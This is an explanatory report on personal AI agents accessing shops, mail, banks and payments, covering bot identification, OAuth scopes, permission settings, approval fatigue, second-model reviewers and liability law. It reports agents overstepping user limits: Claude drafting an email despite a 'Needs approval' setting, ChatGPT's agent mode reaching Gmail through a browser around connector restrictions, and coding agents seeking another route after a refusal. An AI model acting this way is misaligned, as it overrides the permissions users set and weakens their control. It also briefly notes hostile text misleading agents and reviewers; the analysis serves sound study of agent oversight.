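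The Perplexity ruling also puts customers at risk, because if the user is the one accessing the site, the user may be the one breaking its terms. In a comment on McCarthy's (2026) post, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, law professor Eric Goldman warned that if websites can set legally binding barriers, people could accidentally break the law while doing ordinary errands. He also thought site operators need some power to turn visitors away, if only to stop attacks, but he expects them to claim more than they need.

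A compromise would let customers delegate to assistants while shops set conditions aimed at specific harms, such as a limit on requests per minute or a ban on storing passwords. To enforce these conditions, a shop has to know which visitors are assistants.

### How a site recognises an assistant

Every browser sends websites a line of text, the user-agent string, naming the browser and its version. An assistant could name itself there, and Amazon's terms require it to. But any program can copy Chrome's string, so the string doesn't prove which program sent it. Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon identify its assistant and block it.

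If software isn't labelled honestly, a site has to guess whether a visitor is a person or a program, and what kind of program. It can check whether the internet address belongs to a home or a data centre, how fast the visitor clicks, and whether the browser's behaviour matches its stated identity. It can also set a puzzle meant to be hard for software. A criminal's bot may fail these tests, but so may a blind customer's screen-reading software or a legitimate assistant. Comet is particularly hard to detect because it runs on the customer's own computer. Amazon alleged in court that it could not tell Comet's activity from a human user's, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026).

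Signed identification replaces the claim with something a site can check. The best-known scheme is Web Bot Auth, a draft standard that uses an existing method for signing web requests. It works like this:

1. The assistant's maker creates a pair of linked numbers, a private key and a public key. It keeps the private key secret.
2. It publishes the public key in a file at a fixed place on its own website.
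3. Before each request, the maker's software assembles a short text with the name of the site it is contacting, the time, an expiry time and a label for the key.
4. The software uses the private key to compute a signature from that text. It attaches the signature to the request, along with the address of the published key.
5. The site, or a security company that filters its traffic, fetches the public key and checks the signature against the request. If somebody has changed the signed text or used a different private key, the check fails.
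6. The site then decides whether to admit the assistant, slow it down or block it.

An impostor cannot produce a valid signature without the private key. Copying an old signature is of little use because it soon expires and is valid for only one site.

The signature identifies the company behind the software, but not the customer, and it doesn't show whether the customer asked for this particular purchase or whether the assistant misunderstood its instructions. Payment companies are building separate checks for some of these problems. Signing is harder for an assistant that runs on people's own machines, because a private key copied onto millions of laptops would soon leak. The maker would have to sign each request on its own servers.

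A site can still refuse an assistant that has a valid signature. Amazon's terms confine agents to the public parts of its site even when they identify themselves, so such an assistant could look up the price of a television but could not open the customer's order history. An assistant that poses as Chrome may be able to reach more of the site. As long as identification mainly makes assistants easier to block, their makers have a reason to avoid it, and shops then have a reason to distrust agents that don't identify themselves.

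### WhatsApp and rival chatbots

European regulators have gone further than US courts in forcing a company to admit outside assistants. The EU's competition chief recalled that people in Europe could once message ChatGPT, Perplexity or smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke on WhatsApp (Ribera, 2026, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*). The assistants used an API that Meta offers to businesses. On 15 October 2025 Meta introduced a policy banning general-purpose assistants from that API from the following January, while its own Meta AI stayed on WhatsApp.

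Italy's competition authority acted first, ordering Meta in December 2025 to suspend the new terms while it investigated. The same month, the European Commission opened a wider case that at first excluded Italy to avoid overlap. Meta let rivals back in for a fee in March 2026 and offered a free month in May, according to Hancock's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*.

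The Commission decided that the fee had the same practical effect as the ban. On 9 June it gave Meta five working days to restore the old terms, under which access was free (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). Disobeying could cost Meta up to 10% of its annual turnover. The Commission had used this emergency power only once before under its current rules. It used the power this time because competitors might be gone before an ordinary investigation ended.

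Meta said it would appeal the EU order. It called the order "regulatory overreach" that gives OpenAI and other huge companies for free a product that European businesses pay for (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Meta had also argued that technical pressures justified the ban and that rivals did not need WhatsApp. The Commission rejected both arguments in its full decision, published in October (MLex, *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*). The order can last until June 2029, and the investigation has no deadline.

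This case lets people message ChatGPT on WhatsApp again, much as they might message an airline, but it does not let ChatGPT read their conversations with friends. An assistant would need that access to find the restaurant that somebody suggested last week.

Meta has argued both sides of the access question. In June it defended its right to charge rivals for access to WhatsApp, and by September it had refused Amazon's request to keep Muse out of a shop Amazon owns.

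### Bank records and phone features

An assistant needs bank records to confirm that the television refund arrived. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 US law, gives people a right to electronic copies of their financial data. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, issued a rule to implement this right. The rule would have required banks to share records for free with any company, including an assistant's maker, that the customer authorised and that met the rule's conditions on privacy and security.

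Banks sued, arguing among other things that they would bear the cost and fraud risk of other companies' products. The bureau, under new leadership, began rewriting the rule in 2025, and that October a federal court in Kentucky barred it from enforcing the 2024 version during the rewrite. By then, JPMorgan Chase had told data aggregators, the companies that fetch bank records for apps, that it would charge them. By November 2025, it had signed paid agreements covering more than 95% of their requests.

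Fees matter more for an assistant than for an app that somebody opens once a month. At a hypothetical price of one cent per request, checking one account every day would cost $3.65 a year. That is trivial for one subscriber, but a free product with ten million users would pay $36.5 million a year.

The bureau also asked who should count as a customer's "representative". If only those with a legal duty to put the customer's interests first qualify, most assistant makers would have to accept that duty or lose the right to the data.

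Phones raise a similar problem, because the company that makes the operating system decides which programs can see the screen, listen for a spoken command or act inside other apps. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to give rivals free and effective access to the features that the platforms' own products use. In January 2026 the European Commission opened a proceeding to specify how Google must let competing AI services use the same Android features as Gemini, and gave itself six months to finish.

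The Commission had already given Apple detailed orders in March 2025 on opening iPhone functions, including notifications and automatic pairing, to other companies' watches and headphones. Apple challenged the orders in court, arguing that they would force it to hand over sensitive data. The orders don't cover assistants, but Apple's argument would be at least as strong there, since an assistant that can read every notification can read the login codes banks send by text message.

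### Owning the service or having to ask

Each large assistant maker controls some of the services its users need and has to ask for the rest.

| Company | Controls | Has to ask others for |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gmail, Google Calendar, Android | Shops, banks, iPhone features |
| Apple | The iPhone, iCloud Mail and Calendar | Shops, banks, other companies' mail |
| Amazon | Its shop | Mail, calendars, banks, phone features |
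| Meta | WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook | Mail, calendars, shops, banks |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | Nearly everything else |

A company that owns a service can build its assistant into it before anybody else has access, and no other company can switch off the connection. Google could give its email assistant, CC, access to the user's Gmail without asking another firm. Similarly, from the day Muse launched, users could message it inside WhatsApp. An outside company that wants to read Gmail messages on its own servers needs Google's approval and must pass a regular security assessment. This is a reasonable precaution with people's mail, but it also lets Google set the entry requirements for its competitors.

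Owning one service does little to get a company's assistant into another company's service. Meta's control of WhatsApp did not get Muse into Amazon's store, and a more capable model would not have either. This supports the view that models are no longer the main obstacle, but the obstacle here is commercial and legal, so better connectors would not remove it.

Meta is trying to give shops a reason to let outside assistants in. It is working with Walmart and Shopify, whose software runs many online stores, on a Personal Agent Protocol, a standard for a customer's agent to deal securely with a business's agent. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, reported that Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, expects uneven uptake because businesses are wary of giving up their customer relationships. A shop with little advertising revenue to lose may welcome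 the extra sales. But Bishop (2026), in *Amazon’s fight with Meta*, considered it unsettled whether the big platforms will agree on common rules, or how money will change hands.

Meta's approach is to charge businesses when Muse helps them complete a sale. Users pay only for more usage or more advanced models. In October 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse and that a quarter of them used it daily. He said shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200. He expects Muse eventually to bring in more per user than the several hundred dollars a year Meta already earns from each American on its apps. At a hypothetical fee of 5%, Meta would earn $10 on a $200 purchase and would need 30 such purchases a year to earn $300 from one person.

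OpenAI has relied more on subscriptions. Subscribers can cancel if they find the assistant useless, so the maker has a reason to serve them well. A maker that charges shops a fee on sales earns more when people buy more or buy from shops that pay. Meta promised at launch to keep Muse conversations away from advertising, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*. That promise does not remove the incentive to favour paying shops, and Osmonbekov notes that Meta would gain influence over which sellers people discover.

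Such a maker would earn nothing from the television refund. If its fee were 5% of the final price, getting the customer $300 back would cost the maker $15.

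## Deciding what an assistant may do without asking

Even when a company allows an assistant to access its service, the user still has to decide what the assistant may do in their account. In the television refund, a user might let the assistant search their mailbox freely but want to see the claim before it goes to the store. The mail provider enforces the permissions the user granted when linking the account, while the assistant's own software determines when to stop and ask.

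### How OAuth grants access

An OAuth scope is a named bundle of rights, such as "read mail". Linking a mailbox usually works like this:

1. **Request.** The assistant's software opens the mail provider's sign-in page in the user's browser. It tells the provider which program is asking and which scopes it wants, for instance "read mail" and "send mail".
2. **Consent screen.** The user signs in, and the provider lists the scopes and asks whether to grant them.
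3. **Token.** If the user agrees, the provider returns the browser to the assistant's site with a one-time code. The assistant's software exchanges the code for an access token.
4. **Scope check.** For each later request, the provider looks up the token's scopes and rejects anything outside them.
5. **Revocation.** The user can remove the assistant in the provider's account settings. The provider then stops issuing new access tokens, though one already issued may work until it expires. Any copies of messages that the assistant's maker has stored stay where they are.

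The fourth step protects the user even when the model is wrong. If the token only allows reading, the assistant cannot send mail through that connection, even if a hostile message has fooled the model into trying.

### Why scopes fit assistants badly

In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder wrote that a program should have only the rights its task needs, a rule they called least privilege. Scopes implement this rule fairly well for a program with one job. For example, a newsletter service needs to send mail, and its programmers wrote the code that determines what it sends.

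The same permission scope lets an assistant answer a friend or send a resignation letter to the user's employer. The provider accepts both because the assistant has permission to send messages. The scope doesn't cover what distinguishes them, which is the recipient, the content and whether the user wanted to resign.

Scopes can also be too broad for the task. The refund needs one receipt, but "read mail" gives access to years of letters from doctors and relatives. Rights also combine, so an assistant that can read everything and send anything can forward any message to anyone. Google's scope for managing drafts in Gmail also allows sending them, so a user who wants the assistant only to write drafts has to trust its software not to send one.

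Providers could offer narrower scopes, but somebody would have to pick the right ones for each task. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) describes MiniScope, a research system that automates this choice. It finds the smallest set of privileges needed by using integer linear programming, a method for finding the best combination of whole-number (often yes-or-no) choices. But even the best choice among existing scopes cannot separate the reply from the resignation.

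Consent screens can also force people to accept several permissions together. When a company connects ChatGPT to Outlook, the administrator can first drop optional permissions in ChatGPT, but then has to accept or cancel the whole request on Microsoft's final screen, according to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*.

### ChatGPT's permission levels

Assistant makers add their own controls on top of the provider's. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four permission levels, though not every user or app has all of them. The table applies them to two steps of the refund, assuming the assistant makes the claim by email.

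| Level | Search the mailbox for the receipt | Email the store to claim the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask | Asks | Asks |
| Allow read actions | Goes ahead | Asks |
| Allow low-risk actions | Probably goes ahead | Probably asks, and may refuse |
| Allow all actions | Goes ahead | Goes ahead, unless a safety check intervenes |

An action may need more review if it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo. OpenAI's examples include deleting a file, changing who can open a document, making a purchase and sharing health information. OpenAI also lists sending an email, without distinguishing a thank-you note from a resignation. ChatGPT may refuse some requests instead of asking about them.

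Users can set a different level for each linked account, so they could be stricter with a work mailbox than with one they use for shopping. "Allow all actions" is available only for some individual apps or accounts, not as the general setting for all apps. Users may also be able to change the level from the approval prompt, either by allowing all later low-risk actions or, for some personal accounts, by stopping the prompts almost entirely.

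Changing the level affects only when ChatGPT asks. If a user moves from "allow all actions" to "always ask", the mail provider will still accept ChatGPT's token. To end the access, the user has to disconnect the account in ChatGPT or remove ChatGPT in the provider's settings.

In a company's ChatGPT workspace, ChatGPT can send an email only if the email provider has granted the right to send and an administrator has switched on the sending action. The permission level then determines whether ChatGPT asks before sending. OpenAI warns administrators that switching off future actions doesn't revoke the provider's existing consent or turn off actions they have already enabled.

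### Rules and checks for dots

An assistant that works overnight may need an answer while its user is asleep. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that OpenAI's dots ask for approval before sensitive actions. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two more controls, which are Custom Rules, where users set their preferences, and a separate check before a dot acts.

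A user might want a rule such as "never write to my landlord without asking me", which no mail provider offers as a permission scope. A model that has misread a store's policy will also probably miss the mistake in its refund claim, so a check separate from the model's own plan has to catch it.

### How Claude compares

Anthropic's assistant, Claude, lets a user set each permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". A user could let Claude read mail, require approval for drafts and block sending. If the settings work as their names suggest, this gives finer control than a single permission level for a whole mailbox.

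In mid-2026, Michael and Roesner set the creation of email drafts to "Needs approval" and asked Claude to draft a message. Claude created the draft without asking, and the browser's log marked the request as not requiring approval. When they asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

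Claude's inference was reasonable, since someone who asks for a draft presumably wants one, and a draft isn't sent to anyone. But the user had chosen a setting that appeared to guarantee they would be asked first. Michael and Roesner found no way to turn off the automatic approval except by withdrawing the tool.

They found the opposite problem in ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, which asked before every action that had a permission setting and offered no way to approve any in advance. The four levels have since given users that choice. In ChatGPT's agent mode, where the model operated a remote browser, users could not set any permissions. Agent mode opened Gmail without the approval that chat mode required, so a user could restrict the mail connector and ChatGPT could still reach the same mailbox through the browser.

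### A survey of 21 proposals

Michael and Roesner wanted to know how people could set permissions for their own agents, as opposed to rules that a maker imposes on everybody. Of 30 papers and proposals, they kept the 21 that described a concrete system for this. Eight were peer-reviewed, 12 were preprints, and one was open-source software without a paper. They also tested five commercial products: the Claude chatbot, Anthropic's desktop agent Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat mode and agent mode, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex.

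They divided the handling of a permission into specifying, deriving and enforcing a policy. Suppose that a user types "only my accountant may receive my bank statements". Typing the sentence specifies the policy. Software then has to derive something it can apply, perhaps the following rule (the format is invented):

```
action:   send_email
block if: attachment is labelled "bank statement"
          and recipient is not "ana@example.com"
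```

The enforcement software compares each outgoing email with the rule and stops those that break it. A mistake can enter at any stage. For example, if the model that translates the sentence into a rule picks a former accountant's address, the software will enforce the wrong rule even if it works correctly.

| Stage | Approaches, from least user control to most |
|---|---|
| Specifying | No way to state a policy; plain language; security labels; a fixed list of options; structured rules; any program the user writes |
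| Deriving | No user input; a model predicts the policy; a model translates the user's statement; ordinary software translates it; the software uses the statement unchanged |
| Enforcing | Only the agent's own compliance; checks by outside tools; a second model; checking code that a model writes for each task; checking code that a model writes once from the policy; other checks without AI; the user |

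Security labels mark data and tools as public or private. The software lets public data go to a private tool but stops private data from going to a public one. ChatGPT's four levels are a fixed list of options. A system that predicts the policy might infer from "get my television refund" that the agent needs to contact one store and nobody else.

All 21 proposals pursued at least one of three aims, but Michael and Roesner concluded that none fully achieved all three.

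The first is low effort for the user, which was a goal of 12 of the 21 proposals. Six of them accept plain language, and the other six predict what the user would allow.

The second is formal specification, which means writing the policy in a language with exact rules so that software can check that it makes sense and has only one reading. Eleven proposals used some form of it. To meet this standard, an instruction like "Don't bother my boss" would have to become a list of people and actions.

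The third is deterministic enforcement, which means that the same action under the same policy always gets the same answer. This is hard to guarantee when a model makes the decision. Twelve proposals had it, and three of those relied on asking the user.

These aims conflict in practice. Rules in plain language take little effort to write, but usually need a model to interpret them. Formal rules are precise, but most people will not learn a programming language to protect their inbox. Asking the user every time is deterministic in the survey's sense, but takes a lot of effort.

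The conclusion that no proposal combines all three may be slightly too strong. The survey lists one system, FORGE, under all three headings, since it takes plain language, turns it into formal rules and enforces them with ordinary software. Michael and Roesner nevertheless name two others, AC4A and PRUDENTIA, as coming closest. Perhaps FORGE falls short because a model does the translation, so the rules, though exact, might not match what the user meant.

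They also found that only six of the 21 proposals clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. Commercial products generally did better, with some lapses. In one Claude Cowork session, for example, the user could not withdraw permission to delete files in a folder from within the app. None of the 21 proposals came with a mathematical proof that its enforcement software worked correctly. Michael and Roesner acknowledge that such proofs are hard, but argue that they are worth the effort because this software is a small part of any agent and verifying it would do a lot to assure the safety of the whole agent.

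The commercial products mostly asked the user constantly or let a second model decide. Codex at least made the second model an explicit setting, off by default, but the setting applied to every tool in a session, so a user could not let the model approve calendar changes while still approving emails themselves.

### Approval fatigue

Asking about everything is less cautious than it looks, because the user has to read so many prompts to catch each mistake. Suppose an assistant asks 40 times a day, and one proposed action in 200 is wrong. The user will see a wrong one about every five days, among 200 prompts. If each prompt takes ten seconds to read properly, the user spends more than half an hour reading for each mistake caught.

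If the mistakes are independent of one another, about one week in four will contain none, and the user will approve 280 correct actions in a row. Approving without reading would have worked just as well that week, so users can easily fall into the habit. A user who reads only one prompt in four will let through three-quarters of the wrong actions, or about one a week.

People approved requests without reading them long before AI assistants. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites Felt and colleagues, who found in 2012 that few users noticed or understood the permissions an app requested at installation, and Böhme and Köpsell, who found in 2010 that people tend to accept a consent box without much thought if it looks like ones they have seen before. Design can help. Akhawe and Felt found in 2013 that the effect of security warnings depended strongly on how they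 were presented.

Experts also click through familiar prompts. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described doing this and becoming less careful with coding agents over time, and some skipped the review when under time pressure. This makes approvals poor evidence of what a user wants. An assistant that learned its permissions from past clicks could conclude that a user trusted it when the user was only tired.

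Some users switch the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80, the agent had automatic approval, sometimes because the user had chosen a "YOLO mode" to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information. For instance, a prompt might show a command to run a file called "setup.py", which looks routine but could do anything the file's author wanted.

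Most of this evidence comes from programmers, whose agents may run hundreds of commands in an afternoon. A personal assistant will probably ask for permission less often, and a letter is easier to judge than a script. But programmers know more than most people about what can go wrong, and they still approved requests without checking them carefully.

### The user, a second model or fixed rules

User approval is useful because only the user knows what they want, such as whether to resign. But users tire of approval prompts, and a prompt may show the action without the facts needed to judge it. Suppose an assistant asks to move a contract into a folder called "House". That looks harmless, but if the user shared the folder with an estate agent last year, the move discloses the contract to the agent. The user permitted both the sharing and the move, and the harm comes from combining them.

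Better prompts would solve part of this. The assistant could add that the estate agent can open the folder, or ask once about a whole plan instead of each step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that products already give fuller information for file edits and plans, but that most prompts in use show only a one-line command.

A refusal can also be ambiguous. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports that coding agents often look for another way after a user says no. This is helpful if the user objected to the method, but not if they objected to the goal. Someone who stops an assistant from emailing their landlord about the rent probably does not want it to use the landlord's web form instead.

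A second model can review actions without fatigue, and it can read the content of a message, so it could tell a resignation from a reply to a friend. OpenAI uses this approach in Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from use inside the company. Of these, 9,280 ran in a sandbox, a closed area that limits the harm an agent can do. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. The second model approved 713 of them and denied seven. The agent found a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

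The reviewing model makes mistakes too, as OpenAI warns its users. The sample shows how rarely it interrupts people, but not how many of the 713 approvals were wrong. Text that misleads the first model might also mislead the second, and users may have no way to see why it approved an action.

Trębacz and colleagues reply that the realistic alternative is often worse, because frequent prompts frustrate people into choosing full access, where nobody reviews anything. They report that the reviewer did well in tests on dangerous actions. This is a good argument for Codex, but a personal assistant would depend more on its reviewer, because an email to a store cannot stay in a sandbox. If half of an assistant's 10,000 actions reached other people or companies, the reviewer would have to judge 5,000 of them instead of 720. At the same rates, it would still stop the user only about 21 times, but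 it would have about 4,950 chances to approve something it shouldn't.

Fixed rules are the most predictable of the three. A $50 limit applies to every payment, and nothing written in an email can change it. The sandbox in Codex is a fixed rule, and Anthropic reports that a similar one cut permission prompts in its own coding agent by 84%, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*. But somebody has to write the rules in advance, and it is hard to write one that stops every resignation letter without also stopping ordinary mail to the boss.

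Asking users to write rules has had disappointing results. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared rules that participants wrote beforehand with case-by-case approval. A rule could allow an action or tell the agent to ask first. Participants who wrote rules blocked less overreach (actions that went beyond the task). Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under their rules, 15 ran automatically, and participants approved the other 133 when the agent asked.

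So most of the failures happened when people answered a prompt. An "ask me first" rule postpones a decision, and the person who later makes it may be less careful than the one who wrote the rule. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the rule-writers saw prompts only for actions that their own rules required the assistant to ask about.

Supporters of fixed rules can reply that the rules should cover only what people can state exactly, such as amounts, recipients and deletions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a similar design. The software first blocks anything on a forbidden list, then approves anything on a safe list, and sends whatever remains to the user. It sorts actions by how easily the user could undo them and how much damage they could do. A second model could handle some of the actions that would otherwise go to the user, and pass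 on only those that look unusual.

In the example of 40 prompts a day, suppose the rules and the second model together form a filter that approves 90% of the correct actions and sends 90% of the wrong ones to the user. The user then gets about four prompts a day, of which roughly one in 22 is wrong, and a wrong action gets past the filter about once every 50 days. If the user reads the four prompts properly, this is far better than the one wrong action a week that the tired user lets through. But if the filter stopped only a third of the wrong actions, one would get past it about every seven or eight days, and the user would be no safer than before.

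The result therefore depends on how well the second model recognises an unusual action. Engineers can build the forbidden list, the safe list and the prompts with today's tools, but distinguishing a resignation from a routine email to the same boss takes judgement, which would improve with a better model.

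## Signing in, paying, and who answers for mistakes

After the user approves the television refund, the assistant still has to sign in to their account at the store. A mail provider can issue a token that only allows reading, but a store without an API has just a login page. Anyone who signs in can usually see the order history, use a saved card and change the delivery address.

### Passwords the model does not see

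The crudest way to let an assistant sign in is to paste the password into the chat. The model then reads it, and a copy stays in the conversation. OpenAI advises users never to do this, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026).

ChatGPT's cloud browser, which runs on OpenAI's computers, at first worked only on public pages and stopped when a site required a login, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* describes the secure login form that OpenAI added on 25 August 2026. The agent pauses at the login page, and a second model checks for phishing, in which a fake site collects passwords. The user then checks the address and enters the username, password and any security code, which go to the cloud browser without passing through the model.

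Since 2 December, dots have also been able to use saved logins from 1Password, ChatGPT's Password Manager or the password manager on the user's phone. 1Password describes its part as follows:

1. The dot reaches a login page and asks 1Password for a login. It identifies itself with a digital key.
2. 1Password shows the user which login the dot wants and why. The user approves or refuses, on their own device.
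3. 1Password fills the password or one-time code directly into the page.
4. When the site accepts the login, 1Password removes the password or code from the page. The dot learns only that it has access.

OpenAI says the model does not see passwords that come from 1Password or that the user types into the secure form. It documents the other methods less thoroughly. Xcelcor found no help page for ChatGPT's Password Manager and no instructions for using a phone's own password manager.

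Even if the password is hidden, the model can still see personal information in the account. Once the dot is signed in, the model has to read the store's pages to do its work, including any addresses and past orders on them. Anthropic similarly warns that its browser extension takes screenshots, which capture whatever is visible in the tab.

The dot also stays signed in. The site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that identifies a returning visitor, and the cloud browser keeps it until it expires or the user clears it. Notebookcheck points out that this cookie gives access to the account without the password or a security code. The user therefore approves the sign-in once rather than at every visit. OpenAI still requires the user to take over for the most sensitive actions, such as changing a password or transferring money.

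### One-time codes, passkeys and handing back control

Many sites ask for a one-time code as well as a password. An authenticator app and the site share a secret number, and both use it to compute a new code, typically every 30 seconds. A password manager that holds the secret can compute the code and fill it in. If the site texts a code instead, the user normally has to type it in.

Emailed codes are riskier because an assistant with access to the inbox could read them, so entering a code would no longer show that a person was present. Anyone who hijacked the assistant could also request password resets and read the reset emails.

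A passkey replaces the password with a pair of keys like those in Web Bot Auth. The private key stays on the user's device or in their password manager. To sign in, the device or password manager checks the user's face, fingerprint or PIN, then uses the key to sign a random number from the site. The signature works only for the real site's address, so a fake login page gets nothing it can use.

Passkeys are awkward for an assistant whose browser runs in a data centre when the private key is on the user's phone. A password manager could use a passkey on the assistant's behalf, but 1Password lists only passwords and one-time codes as things it fills in for agents. Without such support, the user has to complete the sign-in.

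Handing control back can fail too. Voorhees (2026), in *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, tried the secure form the day after its release. From an iPhone, it worked on a site with a simple login, while another site required Voorhees to solve several CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep bots out. The feature did not work in Safari on a Mac, some sites blocked the login, and sometimes the browser asked Voorhees to take over while its controls were frozen. On the two sites where the login worked, the agent found what Voorhees had asked for, so the obstacle in this one reviewer's early test was the login rather than the model.

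### A purchase with ChatGPT Wallet

Paying requires another credential. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, and US subscribers to its Plus and Pro plans can now use it through dots. As an invented example, suppose a user wants a wall bracket for the television. The steps below follow Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026).

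1. The user, who has already added a card, asks for "a bracket for my television, under $50". This is the mandate, an instruction to buy within limits.
2. The dot finds a bracket and puts it in the basket on the shop's website.
3. The wallet shows the item, the total and the card. The user approves with a face or fingerprint scan, which creates a record of the purchase they authorised.
4. The card network issues a payment token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date. Neither the dot nor the shop receives the real number.
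5. The shop's payment and fraud systems decide whether to accept the order, and the bank that issued the card decides whether to approve the charge.
6. The shop sends a receipt and the charge goes to the real card. The assistant should then compare the receipt with what the user approved.

The fifth step may be the hardest. The substitute number works in an ordinary checkout, but Pogorelec (2026) warns in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* that fraud filters may still refuse it. OpenAI now asks shops to recognise signed requests from agents and to work with their payment companies to tell good agents from bad ones.

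The scan in step three shows that the user approved the basket, but not that the bracket fits the television. If the dot has misread the screen size, the user will probably approve the wrong bracket, because its name and price will look right.

OpenAI expects that users will eventually approve purchases in advance by setting a spending limit, a category or a time period. The dot would then pay without anyone checking the basket, so a vague approval would do more damage. In American Banker's *Why OpenAI's checkout 'pivot' isn't a retreat from AI payments*, the commentator McPherson doubts that many people will let agents check out for them until they have seen enough purchases go well.

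### What the payment protocols prove

OpenAI had already tried shopping in 2025, when it launched Instant Checkout, a "buy" button inside ChatGPT, with the payment company Stripe. The two companies also published the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a standard way for an assistant and a shop to exchange baskets, prices and payment details. It includes a payment token that works at one shop, up to a set amount and for a limited time. Shops had to add support for the protocol, and Instant Checkout struggled, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). ChatGPT Wallet avoids much of that work by using the shop's existing checkout.

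Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, focuses on proving what the user wanted. If the user is present, the shop signs the basket and its price, and then the user signs the same basket. If the user will be away, they sign limits for the purchase in advance.

The card networks mainly identify the agent. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol adds a signature to the agent's visits to a shop's website. Mastercard's Agent Pay issues payment tokens to agents registered with the network. Visa's June 2026 agreement with OpenAI ties each card credential to a particular agent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*.

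| Scheme | Who relies on the proof | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic Commerce Protocol (OpenAI and Stripe) | The shop and its payment company | The buyer allowed a charge at this shop, up to this amount |
| Agent Payments Protocol (Google) | The shop, the card network and the issuing bank | The user signed this basket, or these limits |
| Trusted Agent Protocol (Visa) | The shop | The visitor is an agent that Visa has approved |
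| Agent Pay (Mastercard) | The card network and the issuing bank | A registered agent is paying with the cardholder's consent |
| ChatGPT Wallet | The user and OpenAI, and perhaps the bank in a dispute | The user approved this purchase with a security check |

None of these schemes proves that the assistant understood the user. A signed limit of "a television under $800" would allow a refurbished set the user never wanted. The records are more useful in a later dispute, when they can show that a customer approved an order they now deny approving, or that an assistant exceeded its limits. The card networks' rules and the law then determine who pays.

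### What US law already settles

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits a consumer's loss from unauthorised debit card payments and bank transfers. Someone who reports a stolen card within two business days of noticing the theft loses at most $50. The limit rises to $500 after that, and there may be no limit on later transfers if the consumer takes more than 60 days to report an unauthorised transfer shown on a bank statement.

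A transfer is unauthorised only if someone else starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit. Under the official commentary on the rules, if a consumer gives a card to a relative or co-worker who then spends more than allowed, the consumer bears the whole loss until the consumer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission.

Credit cards have a similar $50 limit, which does not apply if the buyer had actual, implied or apparent authority. Cardholders can also dispute a charge for goods that never arrived or that differ from what the shop agreed to supply, normally within 60 days of the statement. The user could therefore dispute the charge if the shop sent a different bracket, but would have to rely on the shop's returns policy if it sent exactly what the dot ordered. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) makes a similarly limited promise to preserve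 the card's existing protections for "eligible disputes".

Contract law also allows purchases by software. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every US state except New York has adopted, programs can form a binding contract even if no person looked at the terms. The drafters treated such a program as a tool whose user is responsible for the results. The federal E-SIGN Act also recognises these contracts if the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

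Businesses are also responsible for their own software's mistakes. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares.

Assistant makers use contracts to limit their liability. OpenAI's general terms of use have capped its liability at $100 or the amount the user paid over the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. At the subscription prices Keverenge reports, that is $240 for a Plus subscriber and at least $1,200 for a Pro subscriber. To recover anything, the user would have to show that OpenAI was legally at fault. Consumer law in some places can override such terms.

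### Europe and Britain

Ortiz reports that OpenAI is releasing dots to Plus and Pro users in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, so European rules now matter more. Consumers in the EU and the UK can cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, so they don't need to prove that the assistant made a mistake, though they may have to pay for return postage. The right does not cover custom-made goods or hotel bookings for particular dates, so booking the wrong hotel could cost the user much more than ordering the wrong bracket.

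Banks in both places must refund payments the customer did not authorise. For online payments, they generally must also check the customer's identity using two kinds of evidence, such as a phone and a fingerprint, and link the approval to the amount and the recipient. These checks suit a purchase the user approves on the spot better than one the assistant makes overnight.

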